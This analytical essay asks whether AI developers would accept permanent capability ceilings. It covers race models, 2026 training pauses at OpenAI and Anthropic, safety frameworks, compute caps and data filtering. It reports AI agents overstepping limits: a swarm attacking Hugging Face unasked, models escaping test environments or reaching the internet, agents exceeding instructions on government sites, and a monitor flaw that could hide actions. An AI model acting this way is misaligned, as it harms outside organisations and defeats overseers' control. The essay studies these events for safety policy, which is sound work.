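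In this model, a disaster costs the firms their profits, which are a small part of what everyone would lose in an extinction. Real executives would also lose their lives, but that still leaves out the rest of humanity. In the two-developer example, a developer with an L of 300 would race against a cautious rival, even though the public might lose millions of times as much. A developer that wants to survive counts one life or a few thousand, but it might have to count billions to set a ceiling low enough for the public.

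In each of these models, all the players agree on how dangerous racing is. They choose how fast or how safely to develop AI, but they cannot pay a rival to wait. In the two-developer example with L at 200, a lone racer expects 70, which is 20 more than it would get by holding back, while its rival's expected payoff falls from 50 to −20. The rival could offer 40 for a promise not to race, and both would be better off if the promise held. Fear alone would not enforce that promise, so developers would need some other means, such as a treaty.

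Supporters of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is best whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that they underestimate the dangers, overestimate the rewards and overlook the fact that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If a rival copied whatever a developer did, holding back would give each side 50 and racing would give each 45 − 0.1L, so holding back would be better for every L. This is a good argument where rivals can observe each other and have time to respond. Secret projects weaken it, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages secrecy.

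### Disagreement about the risk

Now suppose the two developers disagree about the danger. A developer who puts the risk of racing alone at p does better by holding back against a cautious rival only when L exceeds 50/p − 100. At a risk of 10 per cent this threshold is 400, and at 1 per cent it is 4,900. At three in a million, the Los Alamos physicists' figure for the risk of burning the atmosphere, it is about 16.7 million, or more than 160,000 times the prize.

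Suppose both developers put the loss from a catastrophe, L, at 1,000. The one who puts the risk at 10 per cent wants to hold back. The one who puts it at 1 per cent expects 89 from racing alone and 50 from holding back, so it races. If a second racer adds no risk, the cautious developer now expects −100 from staying out and −55 from joining in, so it races too, despite believing that there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The more optimistic developer therefore sets the effective ceiling for both.

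The risk of a race grows with the number of developers. If each of ten developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of being optimistic enough to race, the chance that at least one will be is 65 per cent. This can happen without any of them being reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and secrecy makes it harder for them to settle the disagreement in public.

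The people who remain in charge of building AI may also be more optimistic than average, because those who think it too dangerous can refuse to join a developer or can leave one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* mentions safety researchers who resigned from leading laboratories in 2024, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, because they believed commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. Resigning may warn the public, but it leaves later decisions to colleagues who are less worried.

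Even if developers estimated the risk correctly on average, the first to go ahead would probably be one that had underestimated it. Making everyone more afraid of death would have a limited effect, since the optimist in the example would race with any L below 4,900. Evidence about the danger could be more effective. With L at 1,000, the optimist would hold back against a cautious rival if evidence raised its estimate of the risk from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent.

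## What AI developers have done when a system looked dangerous

In simple models of competition, a frightened developer gains little by holding back if its rivals don't. OpenAI and Anthropic faced a similar choice in 2026, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies accepted delays and costs, but they only paused training for days or weeks, or restricted who could use a model. Neither committed to a permanent limit on its models' abilities.

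| Developer and date (2026) | What it limited | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training of models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments and external tests of hacking ability | Several weeks | Alignment and security |
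| OpenAI, September | Access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities | No fixed end | Astra had reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber danger |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had reached the internet through a configuration error |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No fixed end | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
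| OpenAI, October | Live internet access during frontier training | Until safeguards improve | A misaligned model could affect outside systems |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

### Pauses in training

In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety, and *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that it was slowing down releases. According to OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest planned run ten days later, on 28 August, and began rolling out GPT-6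 Astra on 3 September.

Anthropic had similar trouble. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It did not stop all training.

OpenAI's September pause was broader but even shorter. News reports at first linked it to the company's agents exceeding their instructions on American government websites. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* describes agents that found digital keys to data at the Department of Education but collected only public information. OpenAI later said it had paused because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Both explanations could be true, since the company announced the pause within hours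 of disclosing the government incidents, when it was under pressure over both.

To decide whether it could resume training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. It told the public on 23 October.

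OpenAI could resume training without anyone outside the company agreeing that the danger was over. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. The pause shows that OpenAI would stop training for an urgent problem, but not that it would keep training paused if outsiders thought the problem remained.

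One restriction remained after the pause. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a large stored collection of web pages instead of giving them live internet access, a policy that EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) describes as lasting until safeguards improve. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI announced the change. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that the benefits would justify the burden for a company acting alone, because full isolation might mean moving research teams into the data centres. OpenAI found a less burdensome method, and Anthropic was also restricting access. These restrictions help contain the models, but the models can still become more capable.

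### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence for the argument from survival, because the company did not present it as a response to an accident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. He considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied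 with its safety progress by January.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continued during the delay and would make up for some of the lost time. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were to follow. These moves could slow progress more than the delay itself if the staff stay in their new jobs.

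Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that the 42-day delay in pretraining will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about a twentieth of its length. The effect is small because researchers can keep improving their methods while the large run is on hold. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks his group's model slightly understates the effect. The estimate also depends on the group's assumptions about how AI research speeds up, and it doesn't measure what the company's safety staff achieve during the delay.

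Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders cannot check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The blogger accepts that there probably was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, and the prospectus is better evidence than the essay, which Anthropic could have written without delaying anything.

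### Keeping the ability but restricting its use

Developers have held back releases for much longer than they have paused training. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months, fearing people would use it to produce deceptive text. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. The delay was a real commercial sacrifice, but Anthropic still had the model.

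GPT-6 Astra is harder to reconcile with premise 2. OpenAI's safety framework has two levels of serious danger, High and Critical, and on 1 September the company named Astra its first model at the Critical level for hacking. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A company that followed the argument from survival would have kept its models below the Critical level, but OpenAI built one that reached it and then restricted who could use its full hacking abilities.

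Hacking is a much smaller danger than extinction, so a defender of the argument could reply that OpenAI might behave differently with a model able to kill everyone. That is possible, but it also makes the pauses weaker evidence for premise 2, because they too concerned dangers far short of extinction.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra more because of its behaviour than its abilities. The company had planned a public release in October, but Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that it had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model with the same abilities that stayed within its scope more reliably might have passed. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to fix this problem, since customers also want agents that do only what they are told.

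### What the safety frameworks require

Companies that pause after an incident are improvising, but their written frameworks should describe what they intend to do before an incident occurs. The most important threshold for a singularity is the ability to do AI research.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the High threshold if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would. OpenAI must then protect it with stronger security. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research, or if, for several months, it makes a generation of model progress possible in a fifth of the time needed in 2024. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

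OpenAI's promise to halt is the closest thing to an imposed ceiling in the three companies' frameworks, and it rightly applies near the take-off point. But OpenAI can lift the halt by specifying and adopting safeguards. It also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so the promise may change too.

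The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold for models that can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI" at a comparable cost. The framework recommends stronger security for such a model's parameters. It also provides for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before the company releases the model or uses it on a large scale internally. A good enough safety case would allow the company to proceed.

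Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now relies on public safety roadmaps and risk reports.

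Anthropic's reasoning matches the example in which a cautious developer joins the race because an optimistic rival will race anyway. Yet nine months later the company delayed its next model without any announced promise that rivals would do the same. This was more cautious than its policy required. But the same discretion could also make a company less cautious, and a ceiling has to bind a company even when stopping is inconvenient.

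### Calls to slow down

In July, AI company employees also pressed for restraint in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Unlike the researchers who resigned, employees who object publicly and stay can keep making their case from inside the company, and a developer cannot easily replace the people who train its models.

Amodei adopted the letter's title as a goal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for wanting slower progress. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a group of agents could pursue an unauthorised aim together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

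Amodei's plan had three parts. Each leading company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate globally. The first part was the only one Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. He also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

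In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compared a pause at that stage to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two would be useful, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. On this view, the best time to slow down is when AI is capable enough to be worth studying, which leaves less room for error than stopping early.

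Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that "we need to pace the frontier" and supported independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on Amodei's proposals, thezvi writes that both companies have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators may need to see those secrets to judge how quickly AI is improving itself.

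ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and had pointed to Meta's own delay of a model called Muse over safety and security concerns. A company can hold back a particular model without wanting everyone to slow down, so his position is not reckless. But before an industry-wide ceiling could exist, Meta, one of the richest developers, would have to change its mind or face a legal requirement.

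On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Meta and its more cautious rivals agreed on how to supervise development, but not on how far it should go.

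### Has any developer accepted a maximum?

OpenAI came closest to setting a ceiling on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published the essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

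Under the proposal described in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), limits on AI's intelligence relative to people would rise over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found this harder as models become more capable.

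Altman wrote that the limits could be raised as people become more capable and more confident in the safety measures. Infobae's *Debemos garantizar que las personas sigan teniendo el control* (2026) describes the plan as an expanding limit rather than a fixed ceiling. The proposal also assumes that developers will build AI more intelligent than people, and would limit only how much more intelligent it becomes. If the take-off point is near human ability at AI research, the limit would be above that point. The limit could then stop an intelligence explosion partway if everyone obeyed it, but would not prevent one from starting.

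OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For a text of N words, it equals exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next at position i. A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

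Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is hard to fake on text that a model has never seen. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within a limit on perplexity while its model became a more able AI researcher. OpenAI also proposes to use other evaluations, which would have to detect the abilities that perplexity doesn't measure.

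Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should make the same commitment. If they mean it, this is close to premise 2. But in the same essay, quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Both statements can be true only if OpenAI thinks it can keep control. The commitment would bind the company only if its leaders concluded that they could not keep control, and they have strong incentives to avoid that conclusion.

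Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders believe the companies that build AI should not be the only ones to decide how far it should exceed human intelligence. In an earlier statement with Ilya Sutskever, then a colleague at OpenAI, they argued that the public should determine the limits of such systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

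Amodei (2026) made a similar conditional promise on the same day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great and he thinks safe development is possible. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects Anthropic to recognise when it should stop and then do so. The February policy change makes this doubt reasonable, since Anthropic withdrew a written promise to pause after judging that stopping alone would not help.

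Amodei proposes a limit on the speed of AI development rather than a maximum capability. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei also wants governments to block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he names no specific levels. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and which makes models more capable. This distinction will often be difficult, because a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more capable.

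### Survival or nearer concerns?

The leaders of these companies say that AI could threaten humanity. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This supports premise 1, at least as a claim about what they say. It is harder to tell whether fear of extinction governs their conduct, because a company worried about hackers, lawsuits or regulators would take many of the same precautions.

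The timing mostly suggests more immediate concerns. OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing breaches, and it ended the September pause after repairing the weaknesses it had found. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Politicians were pressing developers to act, and EdexLive reports that incidents involving Anthropic's models had prompted a White House directive to secure their systems. Any company in that position would have had reason to stop and repair its defences, even if its staff were certain that AI could never kill anyone.

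Anthropic's November delay followed no announced incident, so concern for survival may explain more of it. But the delay came at a favourable moment. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and WPXI reports that they rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The rise therefore shows only that the announcement did not produce a visible loss, not that investors rewarded caution. The delay also protected the model's parameters from theft, which is in the interest of any company that sells access to them.

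Amodei's support for binding rules is some evidence that he is worried about more than lawsuits. He argues that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with a new AI law, and a company that mainly feared being sued would be unlikely to ask for that. Binding rules would also cover other companies' models, which someone who fears extinction has to care about. But a leading company can also benefit from rules that slow its rivals, so his support does not settle his motive.

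The motive behind a limit affects how long it lasts. A company that fears a breach can move on to a more capable model once it has better security, but one that fears for its survival would have to stop at some level even with excellent security, unless it had solved the problem of control. All the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted in 2026 left them free to continue once they had improved their safeguards. This may be because they have not yet built anything that frightens them enough to stop for good. Their conduct so far supports the claim that developers will make sacrifices for safety, but gives little reason to expect them to choose a permanent ceiling on their own.

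## Can a limit be built into a model or its training?

Premise 3 of the argument from survival is that a developer who wanted a permanent ceiling could make one. This is harder than it sounds, because developers don't program a modern model's abilities directly. Training adjusts billions of parameters until the model does well on its training tasks, and the developer finds out afterwards what else it can do. A limit therefore has to act on something the developer controls, such as how much computation goes into the model or which texts it learns from.

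### Computation as a proxy for ability

Training compute is relatively easy to count. More of it lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which improves performance on many kinds of task, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For models that share a training recipe, the paper uses the formula C = k ln F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. With the paper's average k of 0.168, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

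Better algorithms also raise ability, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to compute. Over the period it covers, frontier training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while the algorithmic improvements that developers share made each unit of compute only 7.5 times as effective. If that is right, a cap on compute would remove the main source of progress.

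In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a cap of this kind. Governments would prohibit any AI output that took more than 10²⁷ FLOP to produce, including training, and any AI system that runs at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. When he wrote, nobody had trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and that their compute has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ would take about 17 months.

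The total in Aguirre's proposal includes every computation that could have changed the output. If a developer trains a small model on text that a larger model wrote, a form of distillation, the larger model's training counts as well. The small model's own training can take very little compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with 3 per cent of that model's compute budget. Without the counting rule, a developer could build a chain of models, each within the cap and each trained on the output of the one before.

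The same rule would count the work of an AI that designs its successor, so it applies to recursive self-improvement. But the count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input, so a researcher who reworked the AI's design might reset it. The total also leaves out trial models that people discard, so a developer could train a hundred models just under the cap and keep the best one.

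Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He doubts that a compute cap would prevent general AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the cap were quite low. He relies mainly on legal liability and regulation to prevent such AI, and uses the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. His cap could therefore allow models that do AI research as well as people do, which may be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

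### What a cap on training misses

Two models can use the same training compute and differ greatly in ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability varies by a factor of up to 61 between developers. At that extreme, a capability that takes one developer 10²⁷ FLOP would take another only 1.6 × 10²⁵. Any single limit on training compute would be too strict for some developers or too loose for others.

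Developers can also use more computation when they run a model. A "reasoning" model generates a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and often does better with more steps. Epoch AI lists an estimate that reasoning improved early models' results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times the training compute would have. Another estimate on its list is that a single improvement made after the main training stage is usually worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. One such improvement could give a model just under the cap the abilities that regulators expected only from a model far above it.

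Aguirre's limit on running speed is meant to address this problem. He equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the cap of 10²⁰ would allow about 100,000 of them to run one system. Computation used to run the model also counts towards the total limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer that used half of that total on training could run the model at full speed for 58 days on a single chain of work before the output exceeded the limit. That allows a lot of computation, but a limit on training alone would let the work continue indefinitely.

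The running limit still applies to one connected system at a time, so a company could operate many separate systems, each below the limit, and have its staff carry results between them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats the compute that runs trained models as the supply of automated researchers, separate from the compute that trains them. A developer could therefore obey both of Aguirre's caps and still add automated researchers by buying more chips. To prevent this, regulators would have to cap a company's total computation for AI research.

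### How quickly a fixed cap erodes

Suppose algorithms become g times as efficient every year. After t years, developers can do as much with the permitted compute as they could have done with gᵗ times as much at the start. The cap is ten times looser when gᵗ = 10, or after t = ln 10 / ln g years. Estimates of g vary so widely that this could take a few months or several years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the estimate | Stated uncertainty | Time until the cap is ten times looser |
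|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho's 2024 paper with other colleagues | 1.5× to 64× | 2.1 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 1× to 50× | 1.3 years |
| 10× | Best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | 2× to 50× | 1 year |
| 16× | MIRI, median trend | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× | 10 months |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average of trends | The same | Under 7 months |

If governments had adopted Aguirre's cap when he published it in March 2025, then by December 2026 it would have allowed models as capable as those that would have taken 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train at the start, assuming training efficiency improved 3× a year. At 10× a year, the figure would be about 5.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

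The lowest estimate in the table covers only pretraining, between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects two similar estimates, a guess by Amodei of about 4× a year and one of about 3× based on the falling price of using open models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is a guess and the 2024 paper's interval is so wide. If the true gain were at the bottom of that interval, a cap would take 5.7 years to become ten times looser.

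The 6× estimate depends heavily on k. Ho and colleagues had enough data to calculate k for only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama. They found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives a saving in compute of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6×. Using k from each family separately gives 4×, 5× and 20×. The researchers distrust the highest figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

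The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels of ability, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for the compute used to reach that level. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average of the lines weighted by the author's judgement.

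The individual lines range from 2× to almost 30,000× a year. In the discussion of the full version, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that this spread made the method unreliable and blamed two models that had used compute wastefully. When the author removed both, the average fell from 57× to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, so wasteful models explain only part of the high estimate. The critic accepted this and agreed that 3× was too low for the kind of progress the post measures.

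That kind of progress is catch-up, meaning a fall in the compute needed for an ability after somebody has already reached it. Later developers can distil the first model and know that the goal is possible. Under a universal cap, nobody could train a larger model for others to copy, so MIRI's figures probably overstate how fast new abilities would appear. They are a better guide to how soon a small laboratory could reproduce a dangerous model that already exists.

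Ho and colleagues also estimate that if training compute stopped growing, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year (with a range of 0.1 to 0.5), compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. At 0.3 a year, developers would need about three and a half years to make an advance as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By this estimate, a fixed cap on training compute would roughly halve the pace of progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* implies a larger effect, because it attributes much less progress to shared algorithmic improvements.

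A cap could also reduce g itself. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compare the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress comes from running a few such designs at larger scale, progress will slow once the scale stops growing. The experiments used no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, a billionth of Aguirre's cap, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

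Finding new improvements may also require large experiments, because ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. A limit on a company's total compute would therefore slow its research. Aguirre's cap would slow it less, because it does not restrict experiments below 10²⁷ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that past progress may have favoured large training runs because developers expected to have more compute every year. Under a lasting cap, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This would restore some of the lost progress, but g alone does not determine whether AI could keep improving itself on fixed compute.

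Regulators could respond by lowering the cap, which Aguirre would let an international agency do. At a gain of 10× a year, they would have to cut it from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ FLOP after two years to keep it equally strict. Aguirre estimates that about 100 of Nvidia's B200 chips, worth some $5 million, could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a few months. The rule would then affect many small companies rather than only a handful of very large ones, and it would be much harder to enforce. He expects caps to get harder to maintain over the next decade and defends them mainly as a way to gain time.

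### Removing dangerous knowledge

A compute cap limits all of a model's abilities, but developers could instead remove particular ones. In one method, machine unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further to make it worse at a chosen subject, while checking that it keeps its other abilities. However, more training can often bring the removed ability back. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most current methods for reducing unwanted abilities are applied after the main training, and that adversaries can easily bypass them.

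Data filtering starts earlier, by keeping text on a subject out of the model's training data. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject rather than recover what it already learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tests this on knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. The researchers filtered the pretraining data in several stages and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. They then trained the models further on text about biological threats, as an attacker would. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports that the filtered models still resisted this further training after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

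That is strong evidence that filtering can protect a published model against an attacker with modest resources. But the models were small compared with frontier models, and a much larger one might not be as hard to teach.

Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and Rathi found that filtering training data worked better as models grew. They trained models spanning a hundredfold range of sizes, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering whole documents discards every page that mentions medicine, including text the model could usefully learn from, so they filtered individual tokens instead. This reduced medical ability just as much and did less damage to other abilities.

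Among the largest models, a filtered model needed about 7,000 times as much training compute as an unfiltered one to become as good at medicine. This is a far bigger obstacle than a typical compute cap. If compute stayed fixed and better algorithms helped the filtered model as much as any other, a gain of 3× a year would close that gap in about eight years, and a gain of 10× a year would close it in almost four. Filtering also worked when some text was mislabelled, and developers could still train the filtered models to respond appropriately to medical questions.

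Filtering does not stop a model from using knowledge it is given later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a filtered model may recover a missing ability by searching online. For filtering to work, the developer would also have to restrict the model's tools, and users could have no other source of the missing text. Neither condition is likely to hold for long once a model is published.

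### Could developers remove skill at AI research?

To prevent an intelligence explosion, a filter would have to remove a model's ability to improve AI. This is much less likely to work than filtering out knowledge of biological weapons. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is found in a fairly small body of specialised text, and most people never need it. But AI research uses programming, mathematics and experimental design, which a useful general model needs for other work.

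A filter could remove papers about neural networks and the code that trains them. But Epoch AI argues that much recent progress has come from better training data, including practice tasks for models. Writing good programming exercises, with a reliable way to mark the answers, is useful AI research, and a model trained on ordinary textbooks might do it well without having read a paper about neural networks.

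Test scores also suggest that abilities are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues represent each model's ability by a single number, which accounts for most of the variation in its scores. The average R², a measure of how well the predictions fit, is 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results. They cite another analysis of nearly the same data that finds a second factor, which is high in models strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Coding ability can therefore vary somewhat independently of other skills, but this doesn't help a developer that wants to remove research skill and keep coding.

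This is not conclusive. Abilities may rise together because developers train their models to be good at almost everything. Before Rathi and Radford's experiment, someone could have argued from test scores that medical ability couldn't be separated from general ability either. A similar experiment could filter out machine-learning papers and code, then compare the model with an unfiltered one on AI research and on ordinary programming. If the filtered model did far worse at research but about as well at programming, premise 3 would be much more plausible. I suspect the filtered model would lack the field's vocabulary but could learn enough from a few papers in its instructions to be useful again.

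Filters for biological weapons and AI research also differ in who would want to undo them. A developer filters out knowledge of biological weapons to keep it from outsiders, who may have little money or data. But the developer itself would gain most from restoring a model's ability to do AI research, and it owns the unfiltered data and the computers. Its competitors would gain too. Filtering could stop a customer from turning a purchased model into an AI researcher, but the developer could undo the filter whenever it wanted.

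Leaving out programming altogether would be harder to get around, but it would make the model useless for software work and much less useful in science and engineering. A developer that accepted this loss would be building a narrower system instead of a general assistant.

### Narrow systems and stunting

Aguirre recommends building many such systems, which he calls "Tool AI". AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at an expert level but cannot do unrelated work. His rules depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in two would need an independent audit before release. One strong in all three would need approval before training, and its developer would have to guarantee a limit on the risk and include a kill switch that nobody could remove. He would prohibit development above the compute caps until an international agreement raised them.

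It is hard to keep a system narrow while making it more useful. Aguirre concedes that greatly improving one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan poorly, or models that answer questions but avoid advising people what to do. Neither would clearly prevent an intelligence explosion. People can still ask a question-answering model how to train a better model, and its owners can act on the answer.

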